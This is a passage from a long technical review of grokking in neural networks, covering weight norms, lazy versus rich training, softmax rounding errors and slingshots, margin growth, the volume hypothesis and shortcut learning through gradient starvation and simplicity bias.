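With the usual initial weights, none of these tasks showed the delay. Even with enlarged weights, it was mostly less dramatic than in arithmetic.

Grokking occurs on arithmetic tables at the usual weight size, which needs an extra explanation. The decoder has to distinguish about p² pairs when the embeddings are random, but only about p totals when they are well ordered. The weights therefore grow during memorisation and become too large for the general solution. When Liu, Michaud and Tegmark fixed the weight norm at a small value throughout training, grokking on arithmetic almost disappeared.

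That is good evidence that the norm can control the delay, but other evidence suggests that it isn't the underlying cause. The molecule networks were trained without weight decay, so something else must have improved them. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) objects that the theory is too strict in requiring good solutions to lie near a sphere around zero. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still calls the causal relationship between the norm and the delay unclear.

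### From lazy to rich training

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports a direct counterexample, in which a network grokked even though its parameter norm increased during training. The network had 100 hidden units and learned addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent, without weight decay.

They attribute the delay to lazy training, in which a network fits its data while its features stay almost as they were at the start. When the parameters w are close to their starting values w0, the output on an input x is approximately

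f(w, x) ≈ f(w0, x) + ∇f(w0, x) · (w − w0)

where ∇f lists how strongly each parameter affects the output. As long as this approximation holds, the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features. A training step on another example x′ then changes the output on x in proportion to

K(x, x′) = ∇f(w0, x) · ∇f(w0, x′)

The neural tangent kernel measures how much the gradients of different examples overlap, which is the overlap the coherent-gradients argument depends on. In lazy training, the random starting parameters fix this overlap, so two equations that follow the same rule reinforce each other only if their gradients overlap from the start. In rich training, the features change, and the gradients of related examples can come to overlap. On this account, a general circuit gets its full advantage only after training has begun to change the network's features.

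The researchers' main example is a target equal to the square of one combination of D input numbers. In the untrained network's kernel, linear functions have strength 1/D and quadratic ones have strength 2ε/D², where ε is a setting of the network's units. For D = 100 and ε = 1, linear functions are 50 times as strong. The network would need on the order of D² examples (10,000 here) to generalise with fixed features, but only on the order of D (100) with learned features. It can grok when the size of the training set is between these two. Test loss rose at first because the network fitted linear functions, although the target contains none. It fell after about 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, as the features aligned with the right combination.

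Kumar and colleagues controlled laziness directly by multiplying the network's output by a constant. With a large constant, tiny parameter changes can fit the data, so the features hardly change. Larger constants lengthened the delay and small ones removed it, both on the MNIST task from *Omnigrok* and in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues had decoded. Because the initial weights were the same throughout, the experiment separates laziness from weight size. It suggests that large initial weights delay generalisation because they make training lazy. *Position* (2025) accordingly treats grokking as the result of a poor starting point, which one can correct by enlarging the targets or by shrinking the inputs, outputs or initial weights.

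Why would a network leave the lazy regime once it has fitted its data? It can do so without weight decay, though Boursier and colleagues note that the transition then tends to come later and less sharply. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, argue that weight decay keeps the features changing because it prevents a perfect fit. For a network with one hidden layer, squared error and fixed features, the fraction of a pattern that remains unlearned is

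2λ / (k + 2λ)

where λ is the strength of weight decay and k is the kernel's strength for that pattern. If λ is 0.01, the network misses 0.2% of a pattern with strength 10 but 67% of a pattern with strength 0.01. The relative errors are largest for the patterns that the current features represent worst, and these errors continue to change the features. This would help explain how a general circuit can form when memorised answers have already removed most of the gradient.

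The theory predicts a delay proportional to 1/(learning rate × weight decay). Pracher and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 23 with 7,560 networks of the kind their theory describes and 1,890 small transformers, and grokking times followed the predicted scaling in both. But they acknowledge that linear models with fixed features can show the same timing, so the scaling doesn't prove that features changed.

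Measurements inside a network provide better evidence. When researchers trained a network on addition modulo 97, wave patterns in its kernel became clearer between updates 3,000 and 20,000. Training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time. The researchers' simplified equations follow one wave at a time and require weight decay, so they don't explain the network that grokked without weight decay.

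### Measuring the two time scales

If the order depends on relative speed, measurements of both speeds should predict when grokking occurs. The comparison by Song and Ye, described above, largely bears this out, and they also fitted formulas to the two times. The time to memorise random labels grows exponentially with the share of a transformer's storage capacity that the labels take up. They estimated this capacity at about 0.785 bits per parameter. The time to generalise falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. For division modulo 113, their fitted formulas give:

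| Parameters | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | About 210 | About 120 |
| 1,000,000 | About 7 | About 21 |

The order therefore reverses between these two sizes.

Across ten moduli, the model size at which the measured times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which consistent grokking began. But the predicted sizes were typically about 48% too high, and the error changed with the training settings, so each new setting needs its own calibration. Five model sizes also grokked consistently above the predicted limit, a modulus of about 168, but all five were within the estimate's uncertainty range of 149 to 193. Experiments with different initial weight sizes and depths were inconclusive, so this work can't settle the role of initial weights.

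Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tried 384 configurations of networks with two hidden layers on modular addition and division. Of these, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. Their times roughly followed

steps to generalise ∝ width^−0.27 × data^−2.04 × (learning rate)^−0.50 × (weight decay)^−0.64

where "data" is the share of the table in the training set. This formula accounts for 73% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of steps (R² = 0.732), or 82% with terms for interactions between the settings.

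Kataria concludes that data matters far more than model size. Doubling the share of the table used for training makes generalisation about four times as fast, while doubling the width makes it only 1.2 times as fast. But comparing settings by the effect of doubling them can mislead when they cover different ranges. Varying the share of data from 0.3 to 0.97 changes the predicted time by a factor of 11, and varying weight decay from 0.1 to 3 changes it by a factor of 9.

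The main experiment tested only three widths, with one run per configuration. Its exponents for learning rate and weight decay are well short of the −1 that Pracher and colleagues predict, although the two studies used different networks and training methods. The weak effect of width also differs from the strong effect of model size in Song and Ye's transformers. These formulas are useful summaries of particular experiments, but they have not produced a general law for the timing of grokking.

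### A delay without memorisation

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, produced a late drop in test error in a linear network that could not memorise. The network multiplied its input by three weight matrices in a row, and the data contained two features to learn.

Weight decay can keep such a network from learning a useful feature. The penalty on a feature of strength s grows as s^(2/3), so raising the strength from 0 to 0.001 incurs 1% of the penalty for a strength of 1 but barely improves the fit. The network therefore tends to stay without the feature, even if learning it fully would lower the total loss, until noise in SGD happens to make the feature strong enough that strengthening it further lowers the loss.

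From random weights, the network learned both features in about 10 epochs. When it started with only the stronger feature, it took about 5,500. The time to escape that starting state grew exponentially with the batch size divided by the learning rate, as the theory of noise-driven escape predicts, though the researchers varied only the learning rate. In another run, with only 25 training examples, test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs, then fell sharply to near the training error. Training error never reached zero, because a linear network can't store the random part of each answer.

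A late drop in test error is therefore not enough to show that a general circuit has replaced a memorising one. However, this account is weaker as an explanation of ordinary grokking. The researchers set the trap deliberately, and the randomly initialised network showed no delay. The run with 25 examples had a stated batch size of 64, so it is unclear where the sampling noise came from. The networks that Nanda and colleagues and Varma and colleagues trained also grokked without any sampling noise.

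### Image generators learn in the opposite order

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, first learn to produce good new images and only later memorise their training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained these models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

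For a model with 4 million parameters, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, however many photographs the training set contained. Memorisation began after about 300 steps per photograph, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000. The period in which the model generates good images without copying therefore grows in proportion to the dataset. (Kataria mentions diffusion models as a case of early memorisation, but these measurements show the reverse.)

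Memorisation began later in proportion to the size of the dataset even when every step used all the training examples, so the delay is not only due to the model seeing each photograph less often. Bonnaire and colleagues attribute it to the shape of the function that the model has to learn. The function that fits the training set perfectly has sharp irregularities around individual photographs. Networks learn smooth functions first, and a smooth approximation is enough to generate good new images. Learning the irregularities takes longer when there are more photographs.

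The researchers also derived the two time scales in a simplified model whose first layer is random and never changes. The model's features are fixed, as in lazy training, yet it generalises before it memorises. Lazy training therefore delays generalisation only when the initial features are poorly suited to the task.

### What decides the order

Kumar and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of network on random inputs and changing only the labels. They ranked patterns by how strongly the untrained network's kernel favoured them, then used one pattern at a time as the labels. The network generalised at once with the top-ranked pattern, grokked with the 70th, and never generalised with the 100th, given the data available.

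This largely explains why the general circuit can be learned late even though training reinforces patterns shared across examples. When the initial features already make related examples overlap, as they apparently do for images, gradient descent favours the shared pattern from the start. When they don't, the network can memorise answers sooner than it can build the features the rule needs. Model size, initial weights and the amount of data affect how much later the rule is learned.

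The delay therefore rules out only the simple version of the hypothesis, in which the number of examples a circuit serves determines how early the network learns it. A more defensible version is that gradient descent favours general circuits among those that the network's current features allow it to strengthen. This version is harder to apply, because the training data alone do not predict what the network will learn first. Researchers can still test it on small networks, though, by measuring the kernel before training starts.

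## Does the preference come from weight decay, the optimiser or the architecture?

Most of the networks described so far had three things that could favour a general circuit: weight decay, an optimiser that follows the gradient, and an architecture that may make some functions easier to express than others. Pope mainly credits the optimiser. To check this, researchers have to remove the other candidates one at a time.

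| Possible main source | What to try | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Train without it | The network memorises and stays there |
| Gradient descent | Find networks that fit the data in some other way | They do much worse on new data |
| Architecture | Find networks that fit the data in some other way | They do about as well on new data |

### Grokking without weight decay

The best-known grokking run, by Power and colleagues on modular division, used no weight decay, but Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without some form of regularisation. One obvious difference is the amount of training data. Power and colleagues trained on half of the equations in their table, and Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of theirs.

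In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that the amount of data matters because of a rounding error. They trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. Test accuracy never rose for networks trained on 40% of the addition table, while those trained on larger shares began to generalise and then abruptly stopped.

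The error arises in the softmax, the calculation that turns logits into probabilities. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer has a logit of 9 and two wrong answers have −9 each. Relative to the correct answer, the exponentials are 1, e⁻¹⁸ and e⁻¹⁸, which add up to about 1.00000003. The usual 32-bit number format has only about seven significant digits, so the computer stores this sum as exactly 1. It then calculates a loss of exactly zero, and a gradient of exactly zero for the correct answer's logit, although the true values are tiny but not zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse, and it sets in once the correct logit exceeds the others by about 16.

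A gradient of 0.00000003 may not seem worth saving, but it matters a great deal to Adam, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size:

step = learning rate × average gradient / (√average squared gradient + ε)

With Adam's usual ε of 10⁻⁸, a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷ still produces 91% of a full-sized step. Adam can therefore keep learning from tiny gradients, but not from gradients that the computer has rounded to zero.

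The evidence that collapse stops generalisation is good. Prieto and colleagues found that test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began, and that this happened later with 64-bit numbers and earlier with 16-bit ones. When they set the correct answers' gradients to zero by hand, generalisation stopped in much the same way. They also replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows far more slowly:

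s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

Logits of 9, −9 and −9 now become 10, 0.1 and 0.1, so the correct answer has a probability of 98% and the loss stays far from the rounding limit. With this change, networks grokked on three standard tasks without any regularisation, while their parameter norms rose substantially.

This result confirms evidence from some earlier runs that grokking needs neither weight decay nor a falling weight norm. It is still consistent with the efficiency theory, because a network can become more efficient while its norm grows.

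Replacing the exponential also changes the loss function, so the experiment does more than remove a rounding error. Barron and colleagues removed only the error. If m is the correct logit's lead over the others combined, the standard code calculates the correct logit's gradient as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1, which rounds to zero when m is large. They rewrote this as −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is mathematically identical but avoids this rounding. On the rule a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay, networks with the standard code reached 61% test accuracy at around step 1,250 and then fell to 23%, while those with the corrected code rose to 85%. This is the best evidence that ordinary cross-entropy training can favour a generalising circuit without weight decay, though these networks did not reach 100%.

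Two other changes make weight decay unnecessary. Kumar and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer can grok without it when trained with squared error. Prieto and colleagues point out that larger logits overshoot the target under squared error, so the loss does not keep pushing them up. In the same settings, networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise. Prieto and colleagues also made memorisation harder by giving the network each number as a random 14-digit binary code instead of a separate input for every number. Training and test accuracy then rose together on modular addition, without regularisation or a delay.

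### Slingshots

The drop from 61% to 23% is an example of a slingshot, a sudden jump in the parameters late in training. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) found these jumps in a two-layer transformer that closely followed the one Power and colleagues had trained on modular division. They trained it with Adam and no weight decay. It fitted its training data by around step 300, but its validation accuracy began to improve only after step 100,000. In between, the network went through repeated cycles. In each one, the norm of the last layer grew quickly while the internal features barely changed, then the training loss spiked, the features changed rapidly, and the norm levelled off.

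Validation accuracy typically jumped at these transitions. Without weight decay, the researchers found grokking almost exclusively at the onset of slingshots. They saw no slingshots with plain SGD, so they proposed that slingshots are a useful bias of optimisers like Adam.

"The Slingshot Mechanism" tests the link between slingshots (repeated bursts of instability late in training) and grokking mainly by increasing ε, the small constant in the denominator of Adam's update. Smaller values produced more slingshots and earlier grokking. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the network had no slingshots and had not generalised after 500,000 updates. But a larger ε also slows Adam down when gradients are small. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁷, raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ shrinks the step from 91% of full size to 1%. The network may therefore have failed to grok only because its weights had almost stopped changing.

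Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, traced slingshots to the same rounding error. Their account has four steps:

1. The network becomes so confident that the correct answer's gradient rounds to zero on most training examples. The wrong answers' gradients remain slightly above zero.
2. The gradients for each example would normally add up to zero. Now they don't, and the surplus pushes all the weights of the last layer in a common direction. This inflates the signals that enter the layer, which makes the push stronger.
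3. Gradients are tiny throughout this period, so Adam's running average of their size shrinks.
4. Eventually the correct answer's lead on some examples falls below the rounding limit, and the gradient reappears. Adam divides it by an average that is still very small, and the update is about 40 times its previous size. The network's answers become almost random, and the loss spikes.

The spikes disappeared when the researchers calculated the loss with 64-bit numbers and left everything else at 32 bits. They also disappeared when the researchers forced the gradients for each example to add up to zero. In their own run on modular division, every spike came with a rise in test accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 training steps. They suggest that the spikes disturb training and let it resume from a better point.

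Barron and colleagues found that the benefit of slingshots depends on what else controls the weights. Some networks rescale their signals just before the last layer, so larger weights before that point don't change the output but do make each update relatively smaller. A slingshot increases those weights and so unintentionally lowers the effective learning rate. In networks with weight decay, slingshots only hindered training. On addition modulo 31, networks trained with the corrected code reached 100% test accuracy, compared with an average of 94% for the standard code, and grokked faster in all five runs.

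This largely resolves the conflict between the two early results. The division run probably relied on slingshots, because its setup was so similar to the one in which Thilak and colleagues found them. Nanda and colleagues used less training data, a shallower network in which slingshots were hard to produce, and a loss calculated with 64-bit numbers, which prevents slingshots. If the loss spikes that Pope interpreted as mergers were slingshots, a rounding error probably triggered them.

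Rounding can even produce grokking that would not otherwise occur. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) reports that networks with their parameter norm held at a very high value grokked after about 25,000 steps with 32-bit numbers, but had not grokked after 60,000 steps with 64-bit numbers. At a slightly lower norm, results in the two formats agreed. Results from very long runs or very large logits are therefore hard to trust unless someone has repeated them at higher precision.

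### A drift towards larger margins

Rounding errors explain why grokking often fails without weight decay, but not why the network moves towards the general circuit when grokking succeeds. One explanation is that gradient descent on cross-entropy favours large margins, meaning large gaps between the correct answer's score and the scores of the wrong answers.

Once a network gets every training answer right, scaling up all its weights lowers the loss without changing any answers. Changing the relative sizes of the weights to get a larger margin for the same norm also lowers the loss, and only this kind of change can improve the network's answers on new data. Prieto and colleagues found that after memorisation, the updates mostly scaled up the weights. In the output layers, the cosine similarity between the update and the scaling direction rose to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

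Earlier theory had shown that, for a broad class of networks, gradient descent nevertheless keeps improving the margin relative to the norm. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, describe the solution that training approaches late on as the answer to this problem:

minimise ½ × (parameter norm)², subject to a margin of at least 1 on every training example

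This is close to what Varma and colleagues mean by efficiency. Gradient descent finds an efficient solution faster with weight decay, but has some tendency to find one without it.

On its own, this tendency acts extremely slowly. In the simplest case, the gradient shrinks like e⁻ᵐ as the margin m grows, so the margin after t steps is roughly the natural logarithm of t. A margin of 16 takes about 9 million steps, and a margin of 32 takes about 80 trillion. Lyu and colleagues report that a network trained on modular addition without weight decay eventually generalises perfectly, without a sharp jump. But Liu and colleagues cite an estimate from the same work that this would take plain gradient descent about 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

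Prieto and colleagues sped up generalisation by removing the part of each gradient that points along the weights and so only rescales them. For weights (3, 4) and gradient (1, 0), that part is (0.36, 0.48), so they would use only the remainder, (0.64, −0.48). A transformer trained this way with SGD on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no weight decay and no period of memorisation. A step at right angles to the weights can't reduce their norm, so shrinking the parameters played no part in this result. Weight decay may help largely in the same way, by cancelling the growth in the weights that would otherwise take up most of each update.

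Lyu and colleagues proved that the jump in test accuracy can be sharp when weight decay is small. For networks whose initial weights are scaled up by a large factor α, the jump comes at a time of about ln(α)/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay. The estimate in *Omnigrok* has the same form, but Lyu and colleagues also proved that the network stays at the early solution until just before this time and leaves it just after.

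They also showed that large margins don't guarantee generalisation. They trained a simple network whose smallest-norm solution tends to rely on few inputs. When the true rule involved only three inputs, the network grokked. On a dataset that suited the early solution better, it reached perfect test accuracy and then suddenly lost much of it. They call this misgrokking.

Varma and colleagues suggested that other influences, including the implicit biases of gradient descent, add to the effect of weight decay, and that the speed of grokking depends on the total. If so, weaker weight decay would delay grokking but not prevent it. This fits the later experiments well, as long as rounding errors don't stop training first.

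### The volume hypothesis

The other possibility is that most networks that fit the training data generalise, so gradient descent contributes little to the preference. Every possible network is a point in parameter space, which has one dimension for each parameter. According to the volume hypothesis, generalising solutions take up far more of this space than memorising ones, so an optimiser is likely to end up at one. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) defines the hypothesis more broadly, as the idea that relative volume is the main influence, other than the loss, on which networks gradient descent produces.

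The model with one shared weight and 100 private weights shows how this could work. Suppose you draw all 101 weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and keep only the draws in which every training logit is almost exactly 1. In these draws, the shared weight averages 0.990 and is rarely more than 0.2 away from that. A shared weight near 0 would require all 100 private weights to be near 1, which is far less likely than all of them being near 0. The draws therefore rely on the shared weight as much as the solution that gradient descent found, even though they involve no training.

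They do worse on new examples, however. The private weight of a new example is still random, so its logit is about 0.99 plus noise, and it has the right sign only 84% of the time. Gradient descent from zero leaves that private weight at 0 and gets the sign right every time. But if gradient descent starts from random weights drawn from the same bell curve, it ends up with exactly the same range of solutions as sampling does. In this model, then, gradient descent owes its advantage entirely to its starting point. (The match is exact because the logits are simple sums of the weights, which isn't true of most networks.)

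A similar argument explains why sampling should improve with more data. Suppose the true rule fills one millionth of the parameter space, and every other function has an even chance of getting each training example right. After 20 examples, about one in a million of the wrong functions still fits, so a random network that fits the data has about a 50% chance of implementing the true rule. After 30 examples, the chance is 99.9%. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes a general version of this argument, in which the data needed grows only with the logarithm of the rule's rarity.

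The volume explanation requires the true rule to fill a reasonable share of the space, which it would if random parameters mostly compute simple functions. Pakman and colleagues therefore think simplicity is the better explanation and volume is a consequence of it. They object that "generalising well" depends on which new examples you test as well as on the training set.

### Sampling networks at random

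*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard et al., 2021) argued that SGD finds a given function about as often as one would by sampling networks at random and keeping only those that fit the training data. The networks kept this way generalised, and their predictions on test data correlated strongly with those of trained networks. Pakman and colleagues note that the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) then proposed the volume hypothesis and claimed that neural networks would generalise without any bias from gradient descent.

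Later tests disagreed with each other, according to Pakman and colleagues:

- Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random weights until a network classified all its training examples correctly. These networks generalised worse than networks trained by SGD. They attributed the opposite result of Chiang and co-authors to how those experiments set the initial weights and normalised the loss. Because guessing is so slow, they could use only two classes and at most 32 training examples.
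- Yang and co-authors (2026) used methods from molecular physics to estimate how much of the parameter space has a given training loss and test performance. They used much more data. In many of their models, the most common solutions with low training loss generalised as well as highly tuned SGD or better, though in one example this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, so they tested amounts in between. They used small image classifiers with about 76,000 to 152,000 parameters, whose weights could only be 1 or −1. Because random guessing would have taken too long to find a solution, they used a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time, and made it progressively less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often. They estimated how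 many networks had each combination from how strongly they had to correct the walk to make it visit all combinations equally. Some of these runs took more than three weeks.

For the smallest of their three designs, the table compares the most common test accuracy among random networks that fit all the training images with the average test accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent. There are ten classes, so guessing would give 10%. The last column, calculated from their results, is the random networks' error rate divided by the trained networks' error rate.

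| Dataset | Training images | Random networks that fit | Gradient descent | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| MNIST (digits) | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| MNIST (digits) | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

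With 600 images, a typical random network that fits the data already classifies two thirds to three quarters of new images correctly. Reinforcement can't have caused this, because these networks were never trained. Gradient descent still does better in every row, but its lead in percentage points shrinks as the training set grows. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

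This conclusion calls for some caution. On the digits, the gap in accuracy shrank partly because both methods were approaching 100%. Random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones with 30 images, but 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing images, gradient descent's advantage shrank in both accuracy and the ratio of errors. The experiment also stopped at 600 images and used an unusual type of network, so it's unclear whether the gap would eventually close.

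The noise in SGD does not explain the advantage either. Computing each gradient on the whole training set did better than using small random batches in 16 of the 18 comparisons across the three designs, although the differences were often no larger than the variation between runs.

The theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorisation, in which a model fills in a table by multiplying several smaller or equal-sized tables. It proves that the volume hypothesis fails when the model is wide compared with its depth, so gradient descent is necessary for good generalisation in that case, and that the hypothesis holds when the model is deep compared with its width.

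Pope had considered this challenge in his original post. He accepted that networks are strongly biased towards simple functions before any training, but argued that SGD could also have a bias towards general circuits. Similar predictions from sampled and trained networks don't show that the same mechanism produced them, because many ways of learning pick up common patterns and struggle with outliers. He also expected the two biases to favour much the same circuits, since a general circuit is usually simpler than the collection of shallow ones it replaces, and suggested that they might differ mainly in speed. This is a reasonable reply, but he concedes a lot by making it, because if both biases favour the same circuits, we can't work out which is responsible from evidence that networks generalise.

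### Grokking as slow relaxation

*How to explain grokking* (2024) offers a reason why a grokking network spends so long among memorising solutions, even if generalising ones are common. It compares the solutions that fit the training data to a landscape of narrow ravines, where the network memorises, and wide valleys, where it generalises. Gradient descent reaches a ravine quickly. With almost no gradient left, the network then wanders at random until it finds a valley. A random walk takes about n² steps to cover a distance that a direct path covers in n. If both stages cover similar distances, a network that memorises in 1,000 steps should grok after about 1,000,000, as the division network did.

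That match is probably a coincidence. On S5, less training data greatly lengthened the time to generalise but hardly changed the time to memorise, so the generalisation time can't simply be the square of the memorisation time. The account also has the same problems as Shah's idea of random drift.

In a related account, *Is grokking a computational glass relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang, Yang and Zhang (2025) compared memorisation to glass. When a liquid cools too fast, its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement and take a very long time to settle into a more stable one. They proposed that a network gets stuck in the same way when its training loss falls too quickly. They estimated that generalising solutions to a modular arithmetic task take up much more of the parameter space than memorising ones, and found no bottleneck between the two. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports that solutions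 that take up more of the parameter space had a particularly large advantage in this setting.

In August 2026, Chan, Zhang and colleagues tried to free such a network by shuffling its parameters (*Tunneling the Loss Landscape*). They borrowed the idea from simulations of glass, in which swapping particles helps the material settle. They trained a one-layer transformer on the rule x² + y modulo 67. Whenever its path through parameter space became nearly straight over 20 epochs, the program swapped the values of random pairs of parameters within a layer, using as many pairs as 1% of the layer's parameter count. It reversed the swap if the training loss rose above its level at the start of training.

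The networks with swaps reached 99% test accuracy after about 650 epochs, compared with about 3,000 for networks trained with weight decay. Adding random noise to the parameters sped up generalisation by a similar amount. The networks with swaps or noise used no weight decay, and a swap doesn't change the parameter norm.

This result supports Pope's suggestion that grokking needs something to disrupt the memorised answers, and that weight decay is only one way to do it. It is weaker evidence for the volume hypothesis, because Adam kept training the networks between swaps. The swaps may have moved the network to a more common kind of solution, as the researchers believe, or they may have damaged the stored answers so that larger gradients could rebuild them in shared form, which is closer to Pope's account. Running the swaps without gradient descent could separate these explanations. The result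 also comes from a single task, and the researchers chose settings to make each method grok as early as possible.

### Grokking outside neural networks

Some models grok without having circuits in any ordinary sense. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* reports delayed generalisation in linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers used two training examples, each with one useful input and three useless ones. They started with a weight of 0.0005 on the useful input and 0.9 on each useless one. The model soon fitted the two examples, but its accuracy on new ones lagged from about epoch 20 to epoch 1,000. It caught up by around epoch 2,000, as weight decay reduced the model's reliance on the useless inputs.

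They found a similar delay in Gaussian processes, which predict the answer for a new example from its similarity to the training examples. Training adjusted the overall strength of the similarity and how quickly it fell with distance. In one task, only three of the 40 inputs were relevant.

In both kinds of model, grokking disappeared when the researchers removed the penalty on complexity. Linear regression stopped grokking for the same reason as the shared-weight model, which could not leave its memorised answers without weight decay. Both kinds of model show that delayed generalisation doesn't require competing circuits. But the researchers trained them with SGD and Adam, so the results don't establish that the preference is independent of gradient descent.

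*Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar et al., 2024) reports grokking on modular arithmetic with a kernel method, which predicts from similarity to the training examples and can calculate its best fit directly, without gradient descent on parameters. After each fit, the method measures how strongly its predictions respond to changes in each input, adjusts its measure of similarity to emphasise the inputs with the strongest effect, and fits the data again. (The "average gradient outer product" in the paper's subtitle uses gradients with respect to the inputs.) Prieto and colleagues cite this result as evidence that grokking is not specific to neural networks or gradient-based training.

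This seriously challenges the claim that reinforcement by gradient descent is necessary. The kernel method has no circuits that compete for updates and no stored answers that fade while it trains on other examples. But like a grokking network, it gradually learns which features of the input matter, and each feature it strengthens affects its predictions on many examples at once.

### What is left for gradient descent

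The preference evidently has sources other than gradient descent. Random networks that fit enough data also tend to use what the examples have in common, as does a kernel method that learns features. Weight decay strengthens the preference but is not essential to it.

Speed does seem specific to gradient descent. A random search gains nothing from a network that is nearly right, whereas gradient descent can strengthen a partly formed general circuit as soon as it starts to help. Pakman and colleagues needed weeks of computation to map solutions for 600 small images, though gradient descent finds a solution quickly. In Pope's terms, reinforcement by many examples may do more to explain why training finds general circuits in a practical amount of time than why those circuits win.

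Larger margins could also account for some of gradient descent's lead over random sampling, since a sampler that accepts any network with perfect training accuracy doesn't select for them. Pakman and colleagues compared networks with the same training accuracy but did not match their margins, so we can't tell from their results whether the lead comes from larger margins or from reinforcement by many examples.

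## When does gradient descent settle for shortcuts or memorisation?

A shortcut relies on something that new examples lack, so it can fit every training example and still fail elsewhere, like the toy addition rule that stops at 9. Shortcuts don't contradict Pope's hypothesis, because it concerns only training examples. Networks that keep memorised answers when they could have learned a rule are a more serious problem for it.

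### The chess book with red arrows

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) discusses a thought experiment in which a network learns from a chess book where a red arrow marks the best move in every position. Suppose the book has 1,000 positions. A circuit that follows the arrows is right on all 1,000, so no circuit could be more general in Pope's sense. It is also simple, but it is useless in a position without an arrow. A circuit that plays chess well is right on the same 1,000 positions and on new ones.

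The number of examples can't decide between these circuits, but how strongly each weight affects the output can. As an illustration with invented numbers, let a model choose between a good move and a bad one, and let the logit for the good move be

w1 + 0.1 × w2

where w1 is the arrow weight and w2 the chess weight. Both start at zero. With cross-entropy, the arrow's part of the logit grows 100 times as fast as the chess part. If the book had no arrows, the chess weight alone would make the model 99% confident after about 10,260 units of training time (the learning rate times the number of steps). With arrows, the model is 99% confident after about 102 units, and from then on the gradient is tiny for both weights. After 10,260 units, the model gives the good move a probability of only 52% when there is no arrow.

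*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term *gradient starvation* for this effect, in the case where frequent features leave too little gradient for rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues extended the term to features of different strengths. They proved that in a lazy network with two overlapping features, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. In the illustration, the shortcut is more efficient as well as faster to learn. A logit of 1 takes a norm of 1 from the arrow weight but 10 from the chess weight, so weight decay wouldn't help the chess circuit.

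### Simple features that crowd out better ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Harshay Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested what real networks learn when several features predict the answer. They counted a feature as simpler if a boundary using only that feature needs fewer straight pieces to separate the classes as well as possible.

In one dataset, each example was a list of 50 numbers. The first number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separated the classes. Each of the other 49 fell into one of five bands that alternated between the classes, so separating them took four thresholds. Any one of the 50 numbers was enough to classify every example.

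To find out which numbers a trained network used, the researchers shuffled some of them across examples. Shuffling the simple number reduced the network to guessing, while shuffling all 49 others didn't change its answers and barely changed its logits. Yet when the researchers removed the simple number from the data, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. The result was similar for images that showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck. Four standard image classifiers relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on those alone.

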